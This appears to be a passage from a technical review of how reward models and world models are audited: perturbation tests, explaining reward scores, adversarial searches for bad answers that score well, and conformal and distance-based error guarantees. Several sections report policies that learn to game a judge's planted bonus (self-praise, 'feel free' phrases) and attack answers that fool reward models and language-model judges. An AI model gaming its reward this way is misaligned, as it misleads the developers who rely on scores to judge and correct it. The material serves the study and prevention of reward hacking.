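| Typos | 11 | 0.16 |
| **To the answers** | | |
| Greater length and detail | 4 | 0.00 |
| Markdown formatting | 9 | 0.08 |
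| Synonyms | 20 | 0.29 |
| Translation | 22 | 0.45 |
| Translation with more structure and detail | 11 | 0.14 |

Translation and synonyms did the most harm overall, but Markdown formatting caused the largest single loss, with an effect size of 0.91 for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct. Longer answers raised confidence in half the models and lowered it in the other half.

In the results published by Zang and colleagues, 15 of the 26 models had significant losses under both kinds of change, seven had them only when the answers changed, and four had none. That makes 22 models with significant losses under at least one kind of change, but Zang and colleagues write that 21 failed under both.

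Losses were about as common in safety as in chat, and much less common in mathematics and code.

| Subject | Models with any significant loss | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 22 | 0.91 |
| Safety, where the better answer helps | 21 | 1.55 |
| Safety, where the better answer refuses | 19 | 1.22 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 0.27 |
| Code | 8 | 0.37 |

Too little data doesn't explain the difference, because the tests on mathematics could have detected smaller losses than the tests on chat. The steps between values in the paper's accuracy results imply about 529 mathematics pairs and 129 chat pairs. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust where the criteria are objective and brittle where they are subjective. Another possible explanation is that some models' confidence on the mathematics and code pairs was already near 0.5, which left it little room to fall. A model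 that gave every answer the same score would pass all ten tests.

The two safety subsets show a different pattern for some models. When a random username follows the prompt, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM's confidence in the better answer falls if that answer is helpful (an effect size of 0.87) and rises if it is a refusal (−0.89). The username appears to make this model favour refusals in general. Quotation marks have the opposite effect on internlm2-20b-reward, whose confidence rises for helpful answers (−1.00) and falls for refusals (0.54). An auditor who averaged the two subsets would see much smaller effects and could miss the shift.

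The results also depend on which pairs the auditor starts with. Zang and colleagues repeated the chat audit on pairs from RewardBench, an older benchmark. Longer answers caused significant losses in four models on RM-Bench and in 20 on RewardBench. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the effect size changed from −0.38 on RM-Bench to 0.42 on RewardBench. An auditor who describes this model as weak or strong on long answers therefore has to say which kind of pairs the description covers.

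Some numbers from this comparison need checking. For Qwen3-8B, four of the five prompt changes have the same effect size on both benchmarks to three decimal places, which is very unlikely with different data.

### Is a loss of confidence an error?

These tests assume the original human preference still holds after the change. If the change makes the better answer worse or the worse answer better, the reward model should be less confident in that preference.

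Some of Zang and colleagues' own examples change the answer's meaning. In one, the prompt describes a month that starts on a Monday, and the original answer correctly works out that the 23rd is a Tuesday. The longer version miscalculates and concludes that it is a Wednesday. In their example of synonym replacement, the original answer calls the Danish dish flæskesteg "roast beef", although its recipe uses pork belly. The new version corrects this by calling it pork throughout. Their example of a structured translation adds a remark about the complexity of the life sciences. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* likewise notes that some of the changes in *reWordBench*, such as converting text to speech and back, may not fully preserve meaning.

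Even when a translation is perfect, a fall in the reward model's confidence may or may not be an error, depending on what the score is meant to measure. An English speaker who asks a question in English and gets two answers in Chinese may have no preference between them, so a reward model meant to predict that person's choice would be right to give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the developer wants the score to depend only on the content, the same fall in confidence is an error. LeVine and colleagues' results on translated answers are ambiguous in the same way.

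Zang and colleagues instructed three of the 26 models, which were general language models acting as judges, to ignore language, length and formatting. Confidence still fell on translated answers for all three, but their effect sizes of 0.14 to 0.24 were well below the median of 0.45. The other models had no such instructions, so their larger drops may partly reflect a different interpretation of the task.

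Typos lowered the confidence of eleven models. This test gives stronger evidence of unreliability than adding a web link does, because a misspelled question about cleaning a showerhead still has the same best answer. A user who adds a link may want an answer that draws on the linked page.

An auditor can test whether a change affects people's preferences by asking people to judge a sample of the changed pairs without seeing the originals. Suppose 95% of readers preferred the better answer before a synonym change and 85% prefer it afterwards. If the model's confidence also falls from 0.95 to 0.85, it still matches the readers' preferences. If its confidence falls to 0.60, it is too low by 0.25. For code and mathematics, the auditor can run the changed program or check the final answer again, which costs much less than a panel of readers.

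Even with accurate labels, the audit covers only the ten changes that the researchers chose, so a model that passes all ten may still fail under another change. The researchers did not sample these changes from real conversations, so the number a model fails does not show how often it fails in use. Users probably make typos far more often than they add random usernames, but each counts as one change out of ten.

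### Do the losses predict worse policies?

Zang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that loses confidence under these changes trains a worse policy. They selected five reward models with low risk in the chat audit and five with high risk. With each reward model, they trained two policies from the same version of Llama 3 8B, one on ordinary prompts and the other on prompts that included the five prompt changes. They also instructed the second policy to write some of its answers in the changed styles.

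GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts, with instructions to judge only logic, accuracy and depth. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of the policy trained under the changes was −0.881. The changes therefore tended to harm policies more when their reward models had higher risk.

With ten reward models, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.97 to −0.55. Picking models from the two extremes also tends to produce a stronger correlation than picking them at random. The margin for calling a model unsuitable was the largest effect size among these ten that was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't test a margin fixed in advance. GPT-5 was the only judge, and any errors it makes on translated or heavily formatted answers could affect the win rates. The training prompts came from the same chat data as the audit,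 with the same kinds of change, so the result may not hold for other prompts or changes.

Zang and colleagues argue that confidence is much more informative than accuracy here, because the change in accuracy had a correlation of only −0.261 with the win rate. That comparison is doubtful because the paper has probably swapped the columns for prompt changes and answer changes, and reported losses of accuracy as improvements. For SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, the accuracy changes listed for the five prompt changes (0.512, 0.566, 0.140, 0.279 and 0.473) follow the same order as its effect sizes for the five answer changes (0.774, 0.906, 0.266, 0.458 and 0.696), and other models show a similar match. If the same mistake affected the calculation, the correlation is weak evidence of how well accuracy predicts the win rate.

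### Comparison with accuracy benchmarks

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. About 70% of the prompts came from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

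Questions with several correct answers also test the gaps between scores. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.5 and brown 2.2. Both correct answers rank above the wrong one, but the gap between them is 0.5, while the gap between green and brown is only 0.3. The benchmark penalises this because a policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green.

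A reward model can score high on this benchmark and still have unstable confidence. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score, at 84.1, but its confidence fell significantly under six of the ten changes to chat inputs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 75.8 and had no significant drops in confidence on chat inputs. Both rankings are needed because the benchmark shows which subjects a model gets wrong, while the perturbation test shows which features of an input affect its confidence.

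Benchmarks also vary in how well they predict reward models' performance in use. *RM-Bench* reports that reward models with higher scores chose better answers to code and mathematics problems in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues also found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results, but less strongly with results from reinforcement learning. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, the benchmark's ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. The correlations for two rival benchmarks were between 0.03 and 0.14. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models. If that is how many were ranked, the differences between the benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

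Malik and colleagues found one reason why a reward model's single score poorly predicts the results of reinforcement learning. Policies could do much worse when the reward model was built on a different family of language model from the policy. A developer who chose a reward model by score alone could therefore end up with a worse chatbot, so an auditor should test a reward model together with the policy it will train.

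## How can reward-model failures be found that nobody listed in advance?

Perturbation tests find only the weaknesses that someone thought to test, and researchers keep finding new ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five strong reward models. It found that known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted, and it also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models and another related to answer order.

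An auditor can search for unlisted failures by examining what separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones, training a language model to write bad answers that score well, or reading what a policy writes after training against the reward model.

### Explaining why one answer scores higher

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest why a reward model scored two answers differently, then checks each explanation by rewriting the answers. One prompt asks which of a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit are predators and which are prey. The reward model gave 5.1 to a labelled list and 1.4 to an answer in one plain sentence. One suggested explanation was that the list used bullet points or labels. An editing model added these to the sentence, which raised its score by 1.2, and removed them from the list, which lowered its score by 0.8. An explanation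 counts as confirmed only if both edits move the score in the predicted direction.

The explainer first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 examples. It then proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and the editing model tested them. He and colleagues matched each pair's confirmed explanations with an equal number of unconfirmed ones. They trained the explainer on these sets with direct preference optimisation, which makes a language model more likely to produce the preferred outputs and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

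The explainer here, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gave three explanations for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows the share of these explanations that both edits confirmed.

| Source of explanations | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Explainer, after imitation only | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
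| Explainer, after both stages | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

Training on the reward model's own reactions helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed. The check is also lenient, because a score change of any size in the predicted direction counts. Edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass both parts of the check a quarter of the time. An explanation can also pass for the wrong reason, because the editing model always adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and almost any edit might improve a poor answer or damage a good one.

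#### What else a rewrite changes

A rewrite rarely changes only one feature. One example in the study tests whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that ask the user which type of wave they mean. The editing model added such a question to a poor answer, and the score rose from −4.2 to −1.7. But the new question replaced an irrelevant one about water waves on the moon, and removing that question may account for part of the rise. In another example, the editing model moved the direct answer (that cattle cannot fly) from before the explanation to after it, and also reworded the explanation.

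He and colleagues try to limit this by first having a language model pick out the short phrases that show the feature. They then tell the editing model to make its changes around those phrases and leave everything else alone, including mistakes. Two language-model judges gave these edits average scores of 9.2 to 9.6 out of 10 for making the intended change and little else. Edits made without the identified phrases averaged 8.0 to 9.4.

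He and colleagues credit Reber and colleagues (2024) with a correction that uses a second rewrite. Suppose a friendly closing adds 1.3 points to a reward model's score, and fixing typos, which the editing model does whenever it rewrites, adds 0.5. An answer with typos and a friendly closing scores 2.0. When the editing model removes the closing, it also fixes the typos, so the score becomes 2.0 − 1.3 + 0.5 = 1.2. Comparing this rewrite with the original would give 0.8 as the closing's effect. The auditor therefore asks the editing model to put a friendly closing back. The typos are already gone, so the second rewrite scores 1.2 + 1.3 = 2.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 1.3, because neither has typos.

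The correction removes only side effects that the two rewritten versions share. If the editing model lengthens the answer with every rewrite, the second version is longer than the first, and the extra length distorts the comparison. RewardExplainer compares original answers with single rewrites, so it does not remove even the shared side effects.

#### From preferences to faults

A confirmed explanation identifies something that affects the score, but that may be a good reason to prefer an answer. To find faults, He and colleagues took 50 answer pairs for each reward model and kept a confirmed explanation only if the reward model had preferred the answer that people rejected. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining explanations. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspected faults: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details, straying into related topics, firmer wording,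 and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

The suspected faults were then used to retrain the reward models. GPT-4o added a fault to the worse answer in existing preference pairs, and a second GPT-4o call confirmed that the other answer was still better. Each reward model was trained on 528 to 811 of these pairs and an equal number of ordinary pairs. A comparison version was trained on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

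| Benchmark and reward model | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardHackBench** | | | |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| **JudgeBiasBench** | | | |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

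Scores on a general test of judging ability rose or fell by less than two points. On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced more than half of each model's gain. Most of the six suspected faults concern style, yet RM-Mistral-7B scored slightly lower on the style questions with targeted pairs than with ordinary ones (75.1 against 75.7). With targeted pairs it scored higher on broken reasoning (84.3 against 79.3) and sycophancy (78.6 against 72.4). The targeted pairs seem to have helped, but the results do not confirm that the six descriptions identify what was wrong with the model.

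### Patterns in the preference data

Explanations can also come from preference data, without a reward model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. They keep a pattern if its association with a label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

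This analysis covered all six subsets of RewardBench 2. In the subset on staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length, formatting or other structure rather than particular words. Markdown headers stood out in the factual questions, and teacher-like openings stood out in mathematics. In the safety subset, the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high with an apologetic refusal as without one. In the subset on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

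These patterns are properties of the benchmark, and a reward model may or may not rely on them. If an apologetic refusal is the right reply to a harmful request, a reward model that favours it there is working correctly. Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on text classifiers show that a model may not rely on a pattern even when it is strong in the data. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10, but when they edited it out, neither of two classifiers changed its predictions as it would have if it relied on the pattern. They tested 13 strong patterns the same way in two sets of film reviews and found that the classifier relied on none of them. An auditor can treat such patterns as candidates, but still has to test them on the reward model by rewriting answers.

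### Searching for bad answers with high scores

Comparing existing answers reveals only the faults that those answers trigger. An auditor can instead train a language model to search for faults, but the training needs a way to recognise a bad answer without asking a person each time.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model for this. The setup resembles Beigi and colleagues' Hacker, with the second reward model in place of a trained detector. Call the target's score r₁ and the second model's score r₂, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the attacking model receives

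r₁ − λr₂

and otherwise it receives a much lower reward. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on both models earns 1 − 10 = −9, while one that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 1 + 20 = 21. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well, because two models can disagree about how good a good answer is. When the team gave both scores equal weight, the success rate in a simulated test fell from 93% to 16%.

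After training, answers were kept only if the gap between the models was unusually large compared with ordinary answers. The correlation between the gap and quality, as judged by a third, "gold" reward model, was close to zero (−0.05) among ordinary answers but −0.70 among the attacking model's answers. Disagreement between reward models was therefore a useful sign of a bad answer only when it was extreme.

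The team attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacking answer higher than the other answer in the pair and a judge preferred the other answer. Four annotators judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced which answers. The table also gives the verdicts of two language models and the success rate of ordinary over-optimisation against the same target.

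| Target | Over-optimisation, human judges | Attack, human judges | Attack, DeepSeek-R1 | Attack, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 83% of the time when people judged the answers and 24% when Llama did. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that these answers can fool language-model judges too. An auditor who used Llama to confirm failures would have dismissed most of the ones that people recognised.

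Attacks transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so an auditor can't assume that bad answers found for one reward model will reveal failures in another.

To repair a reward model, the team paired attacking answers with better-than-average ordinary answers and labelled the ordinary ones as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, then attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. A policy trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model, although its best quality was only slightly higher. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacking answers were too similar. The process took about three times as much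 computing as standard training.

A failed attack after two rounds shows only that this particular search no longer finds failures. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search cannot find answers that both reward models overrate. Such shared errors were common in earlier experiments with ensembles.

### Reading what an optimised policy writes

An attacking model may produce text that no ordinary policy would write. Reading the output of a policy trained against the reward model shows an auditor the faults that training exploits, but the auditor has to recognise them among thousands of answers that may look fine individually.

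Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a language-model judge that scores answers against a rubric, or written list of criteria. In ordinary training nobody knows exactly when a policy starts exploiting its judge, so they planted a known fault:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, well-wishing phrases, self-praise and a fixed structure. Wang and colleagues trained a small policy with each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score levelled off or fell.

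They dated the start of the exploitation to the first training step at which two measurements both passed a threshold. The measurements were the average bonus, where 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers have the feature, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. The team tried 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most frequent result as the reference and reported the full range. For self-praise in the instruction task, exploitation started at step 478 (range 478 to 492). The fixed structure spread more gradually, starting at step 301 (range 301 to 443).

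An auditor of a real training run has neither measurement. Wang and colleagues therefore built a language-model agent that saw only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step. In its successful searches, the agent sampled steps from the whole run and compared early answers with late ones to guess the shortcut. It then counted how often the shortcut appeared at several steps and closely checked the stretch where the count rose. In one health run, it noticed that more and more answers ended with a "feel free" invitation and dated the start to step 91, which matched the reference.

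Over the six runs, the best version of the agent was off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the gradual run, where its estimate was still within the range. A general coding agent that used the same language model was off by 198 steps. A simpler monitor that judged 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

A separate exploratory trial with a different language model shows why the intermediate steps matter. The agent mainly compared the first checkpoint with the last. It correctly recognised that the final answers exploited the judge, but it reported that the exploitation started at the last step, 631, when the reference start was step 116. A developer who relied on that report would have treated 515 steps of exploitation as sound training and might have released a checkpoint from that period.

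The agents identified when a change happened more accurately than what had changed. In the "feel free" run, two versions cited the phrase as evidence but labelled the fault "length inflation" and "self-praise framing". An auditor who copied either label into a report would describe the wrong region. All six test runs contained an exploited fault, so they do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a policy that wasn't exploiting one.

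In the other two runs, the policy never learned to exploit the planted fault, although the judge had it throughout. An auditor who reads a policy's answers can therefore miss faults that the policy has not yet discovered. Wang and colleagues found that policies discovered a fault sooner if the feature it rewarded was already more common in good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at that stage, and the policies took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it, so an auditor who read the output of a shorter run would have missed it.

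### From single failures to a described region

After finding a hundred bad answers with high scores, an auditor still has to group the failures, state a rule that covers each group, and test each rule on inputs that weren't used to find it. Without these steps, a developer won't know which other inputs to distrust.

The method He and colleagues used to summarise preferences can be used for grouping. They converted explanations from 100 pairs into numerical representations of their meaning, clustered the similar ones, and had language models write one description per cluster and merge overlapping descriptions. This left 15 general preferences for RM-Mistral-7B. They also discarded patterns specific to one task or subject. An auditor should keep these patterns, because a reward model may fail only on one subject, such as legal questions.

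The rule must be precise enough that two people would agree on whether it covers an input. "The model gives polished answers higher scores" is too vague. A rule such as "the worse answer is at least twice as long and has three or more headers" is easy to write as code, as UNMASK does, and the code gives the same result every time. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that such code cannot express faults of topic, meaning or overall style. For those, the auditor needs a written definition and has to measure how consistently people or language models apply it.

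The test on fresh inputs is necessary because an auditor who tries many rules will find some that fit by luck. Suppose a reward model picks the wrong answer in 10% of all pairs, and the auditor tries 1,005 rules, each covering 50 pairs. Five of the rules describe real faults, with a true error rate of 30%. The other 1,000 are useless because their true error rate is the ordinary 10%. The auditor keeps any rule with at least 10 errors in its 50 pairs. A useless rule has a 2.5% chance of being kept, and a real one has a 96% chance.

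| | Useless rules left | Real rules left | Share of remaining rules that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% |
| After the first 50 pairs | 24.5 | 4.8 | 84% |
| After 50 fresh pairs | 0.6 | 4.6 | 12% |

Without the fresh test, about five in six of the reported regions would be false alarms. Testing the same 50 pairs again would remove none of them, because the chance errors that caused them would still be there. The auditor also has to choose the rule before looking at the fresh pairs, and needs another fresh set if the rule changes afterwards, for example from twice as long to 1.8 times as long.

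Controlling the false discovery rate in the first test would also remove most useless rules, but it would not correct the measured error rates. Among 1,000 useless rules, about one will have 13 or more errors in 50 pairs, an apparent error rate of at least 26%, even though its expected rate on fresh pairs is 10%. Even a real fault tends to look worse in the data used to find it, so the auditor should report the rate from the fresh pairs, along with the rate on similar pairs outside the rule. UNMASK uses both safeguards.

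The fresh pairs also need trustworthy labels. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (2026) that if a judge favours long answers, collecting more of its verdicts without unbiased human labels only makes a biased estimate more precise. An auditor who used such a judge to test the rule about long answers with headers could collect 10,000 verdicts and still conclude that the reward model has no fault there.

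## Can a region of validity come with a guarantee?

A rule that passes a test on fresh inputs describes one kind of failure, but it gives no guarantee about inputs that no rule covers. Researchers have two ways to get a mathematical guarantee for unchecked inputs. One bounds the error at an input using its distance to the nearest data point, and assumes that the error changes gradually between the two. The other, conformal prediction, uses the errors on a sample of checked inputs to build an interval that contains the reference outcome at a stated rate. It assumes that the inputs in use resemble the sample.

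### Error bounded by distance

Knuth, Chou and colleagues set out the distance method in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) and call the region it produces a trusted domain. Suppose that moving one unit away from any input, in the state, the action or both, never changes the model's error by more than L. If the error is at most e at the data points, then at any input within a distance r of one of them,

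error ≤ e + L × r

With e = 0.02, L = 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.1, the trusted domain is every input within 0.2 of a data point, because 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.1. L is a Lipschitz constant of the error, not of the robot's motion, so the motion can change sharply as long as the predictions change with it. Knuth and colleagues also drop data points with unusually large errors, which lowers e and removes places where the model is known to be poor.

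A planner needs an extra margin because the robot can end up 0.1 away from the predicted state, so a step predicted to end just inside the trusted domain may end outside it. The planner therefore uses only states and actions within 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 of a data point.

#### Estimating L

L isn't known in advance, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it by sampling pairs of inputs and dividing the change in error by the distance between the inputs. The largest ratio in a batch of pairs may be too low, because the error may change fastest somewhere between the samples. So they record the largest ratio in each of many batches and fit an extreme value distribution, which models maxima, to those ratios. If the fitted distribution has a finite upper end, they use that value as the estimate of L. For example, batch maxima of 0.31, 0.35, 0.36 and 0.34 might give an upper end of 0.38, and a margin for uncertainty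 in the fit might raise the estimate to 0.4.

This makes the guarantee probabilistic. In the experiments, the margin was set so that each estimate would be high enough with 97.5% probability. The full method estimates three constants, so the probability that all three estimates are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93%. That figure holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches. A goodness-of-fit test can reject a bad fit, but passing it does not prove that the fit is right.

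When objects make contact, there may be no finite L. A gripper might grasp a cube from one position and miss it from another that is almost identical, so the error of a model that always predicts a grasp jumps between the two. The estimate of L can still look fine if no sampled pair straddles the jump. Random outcomes cause a similar problem because two identical inputs can have different errors, so Knuth and colleagues assume a deterministic environment.

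#### Experiments

They tested the method on three simulated systems and compared it with an ordinary planner that ignored the trusted domain. The table shows the largest distance between the real and planned states in any run when the robot could correct its course at every step.

| System | Runs | Guaranteed limit | Worst error, trusted domain | Worst error, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
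| Two-dimensional test system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor drone | 100 | 0.134 | 0.008 | 153.26 |
| Seven-joint arm | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |

The error stayed within the limit every time, although the limit was very loose for the drone. (The paper's text gives the drone's worst error as 0.011, which is also far below the limit.) In a separate test, the arm had to move around a table. None of 20 plans led to a collision, and the worst error was 0.107, just inside the limit of 0.111.

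The bound covers a single step, and the robot stayed close to its plan because it observed its real state after each step and corrected the next action. When the same plans for the two-dimensional system ran without corrections, the worst error in each run averaged 12.84. A rollout inside a world model receives no real observations, so a trusted domain for single steps does not guarantee that a long rollout is accurate. The correction also requires at least as many controls as state variables. An arm with one control per joint does not meet this condition when it pushes a cube, because the cube's position adds state variables.

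#### Distance between images and between texts

An input for the simulated arm consists of about 14 numbers, seven for the joints and seven for the commands. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and two inputs count as close if no number differs by more than 0.2. Three values cover each number's range, so covering every combination takes 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, data points. Knuth and colleagues needed only 2,475 for the arm because they stayed close to movements recorded from an expert. A small greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 numbers, and covering every combination would take about 10¹⁹⁵⁴ data points.

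Real images fill only a tiny part of that space, but pixel distance is still a poor guide to error, as the earlier examples of the shadow and the narrowly missed grasp showed. In text, changing "70 °C" to "100 °C" alters only a few characters but makes the Everest answer wrong. An auditor could instead measure distance between a network's internal codes. But if the encoder gives two scenes the same code and their outcomes differ, the error changes over zero distance, so L is infinite.

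### A stated rate of coverage

Conformal prediction needs no measure of distance and makes no assumption about how good the model is. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the common "split" version, which uses a calibration set of checked inputs that were not used in training.

Suppose an auditor runs 99 real pushes and measures how far the cube ends up from its predicted position. For 90% coverage, the auditor sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 12 mm. The promise for the next push is that the cube will end up within 12 mm of its predicted position. If the new push comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. In general, for n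 calibration points and a permitted miss rate α, the auditor takes the error with rank

(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

With fewer than nine points, this rank for 90% coverage is higher than n, and the interval is infinitely wide.

The argument requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that this condition is hard to verify and often fails in practice. The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn. Coverage varies between sets of 99 points with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the auditor's set could easily give 87%.

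#### Why 90% overall can mean 0% somewhere

The rate is also an average over inputs. Suppose corner pushes make up 5% of all pushes, and the cube always ends up outside the interval on those pushes. If the interval covers 94.7% of the other pushes, overall coverage is 0.95 × 94.7%, or 90%, so the guarantee still holds even though the model is wrong on every corner push. In a medical example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's predictions could fail for every patient under 25 and still meet the stated rate.

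The basic method also gives every input an interval of the same width, so it does not show where the model is more reliable. An auditor can get intervals of different widths by dividing each error by an uncertainty signal, such as ensemble disagreement, before sorting. The inputs with intervals narrower than the tolerance form a candidate region of validity. The 90% guarantee is an average over all inputs, so coverage within that region may be lower. If half of all inputs are in the region, coverage could be 80% there and 100% elsewhere.

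Guaranteeing 90% coverage at every single input would be better, but Vovk and Lei and Wasserman proved that this is impossible without further assumptions, a result that Barber and colleagues restate. When inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution must give intervals of infinite average width at almost every input. The auditor never sees exactly the same push twice, so they cannot use the data to rule out that the cube behaves differently at one precise position. The result does not apply to the distance method because a finite L rules out sudden changes.

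A weaker guarantee is 90% coverage in every region that holds at least 5% of inputs, whatever the region's shape. An auditor can get it by requiring 99.5% coverage overall. The intervals then miss at most 0.5% of inputs, so even if every miss fell in one such region, they would miss at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this kind of approach. The intervals are usually very wide, and with fewer than 199 calibration points they are infinite.

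#### Named groups

The problem becomes manageable if the auditor chooses the groups before looking at the calibration errors. Corner pushes can have their own calibration set and limit, so that the 90% coverage applies to corner pushes as a group, though it is still an average within that group. This requires more trials. Twenty groups of 99 pushes would need 1,980 trials, or 99 hours at three minutes each, which is roughly the time per pour in the real plant-watering experiment. The rules from a search for failures are natural candidates for defining the groups, but they don't cover failures that nobody has found.

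#### Reweighting under a known shift

If the inputs in use differ from the calibration inputs in a known way, the auditor can reweight the calibration errors. Let w(x) be the frequency of input x in use divided by its frequency in calibration. The auditor weights each calibration error by the w(x) of its input, and assigns the new input's weight to an imaginary error of infinite size so that the guarantee still holds when calibration data are scarce. The limit is the smallest error for which errors up to that size carry at least 90% of the total weight.

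Suppose 10% of pushes hit a corner when the auditor collects the data, but a new policy pushes corners half the time. Then w is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for corner pushes and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the rest. The calibration set has 90 middle pushes with errors of up to 5 mm and nine corner pushes with larger errors. Without weights, the limit is the 90th smallest error, or 5 mm. That covers the middle pushes but none of the corner pushes, so coverage under the new policy is about 50%. With weights, when the new push to predict is a corner push, the middle pushes carry half of the total weight and each corner push carries 5%. The middle pushes and eight corner pushes together reach 90%, so the limit rises to the eighth smallest corner error.

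This works only if the relation between input and outcome stays the same. A new policy changes the actions but not the physics, so the assumption is reasonable if the recorded state includes everything that affects the outcome. The assumption fails if the gripper wears out. The calibration data must also include every kind of input that the new policy produces, since no weight can make up for a kind of push that is missing from the data.

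### A world model under a new policy

Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* on a published world model for a Franka robot arm. The model predicts numerical image features of the next camera frame, and its error is the distance between the predicted features and those of the real frame. Across 192 real one-step transitions from 15 episodes of picking, pushing and folding, errors were larger for larger arm movements, with a correlation of 0.80.

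To create a shift, they drew calibration transitions mostly from small movements and test transitions mostly from large ones. They used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws, and repeated the experiment 50 times. They ran one version with the exact weights and another with weights estimated by a classifier, which learned to tell calibration inputs from test inputs without seeing outcomes. The table gives the size of the shift as the total variation distance between the two distributions. The last column shows how many equally weighted points the 500 weighted draws were equivalent to.

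| Size of shift | Coverage, no weights | Coverage, known weights | Coverage, estimated weights | Effective calibration points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

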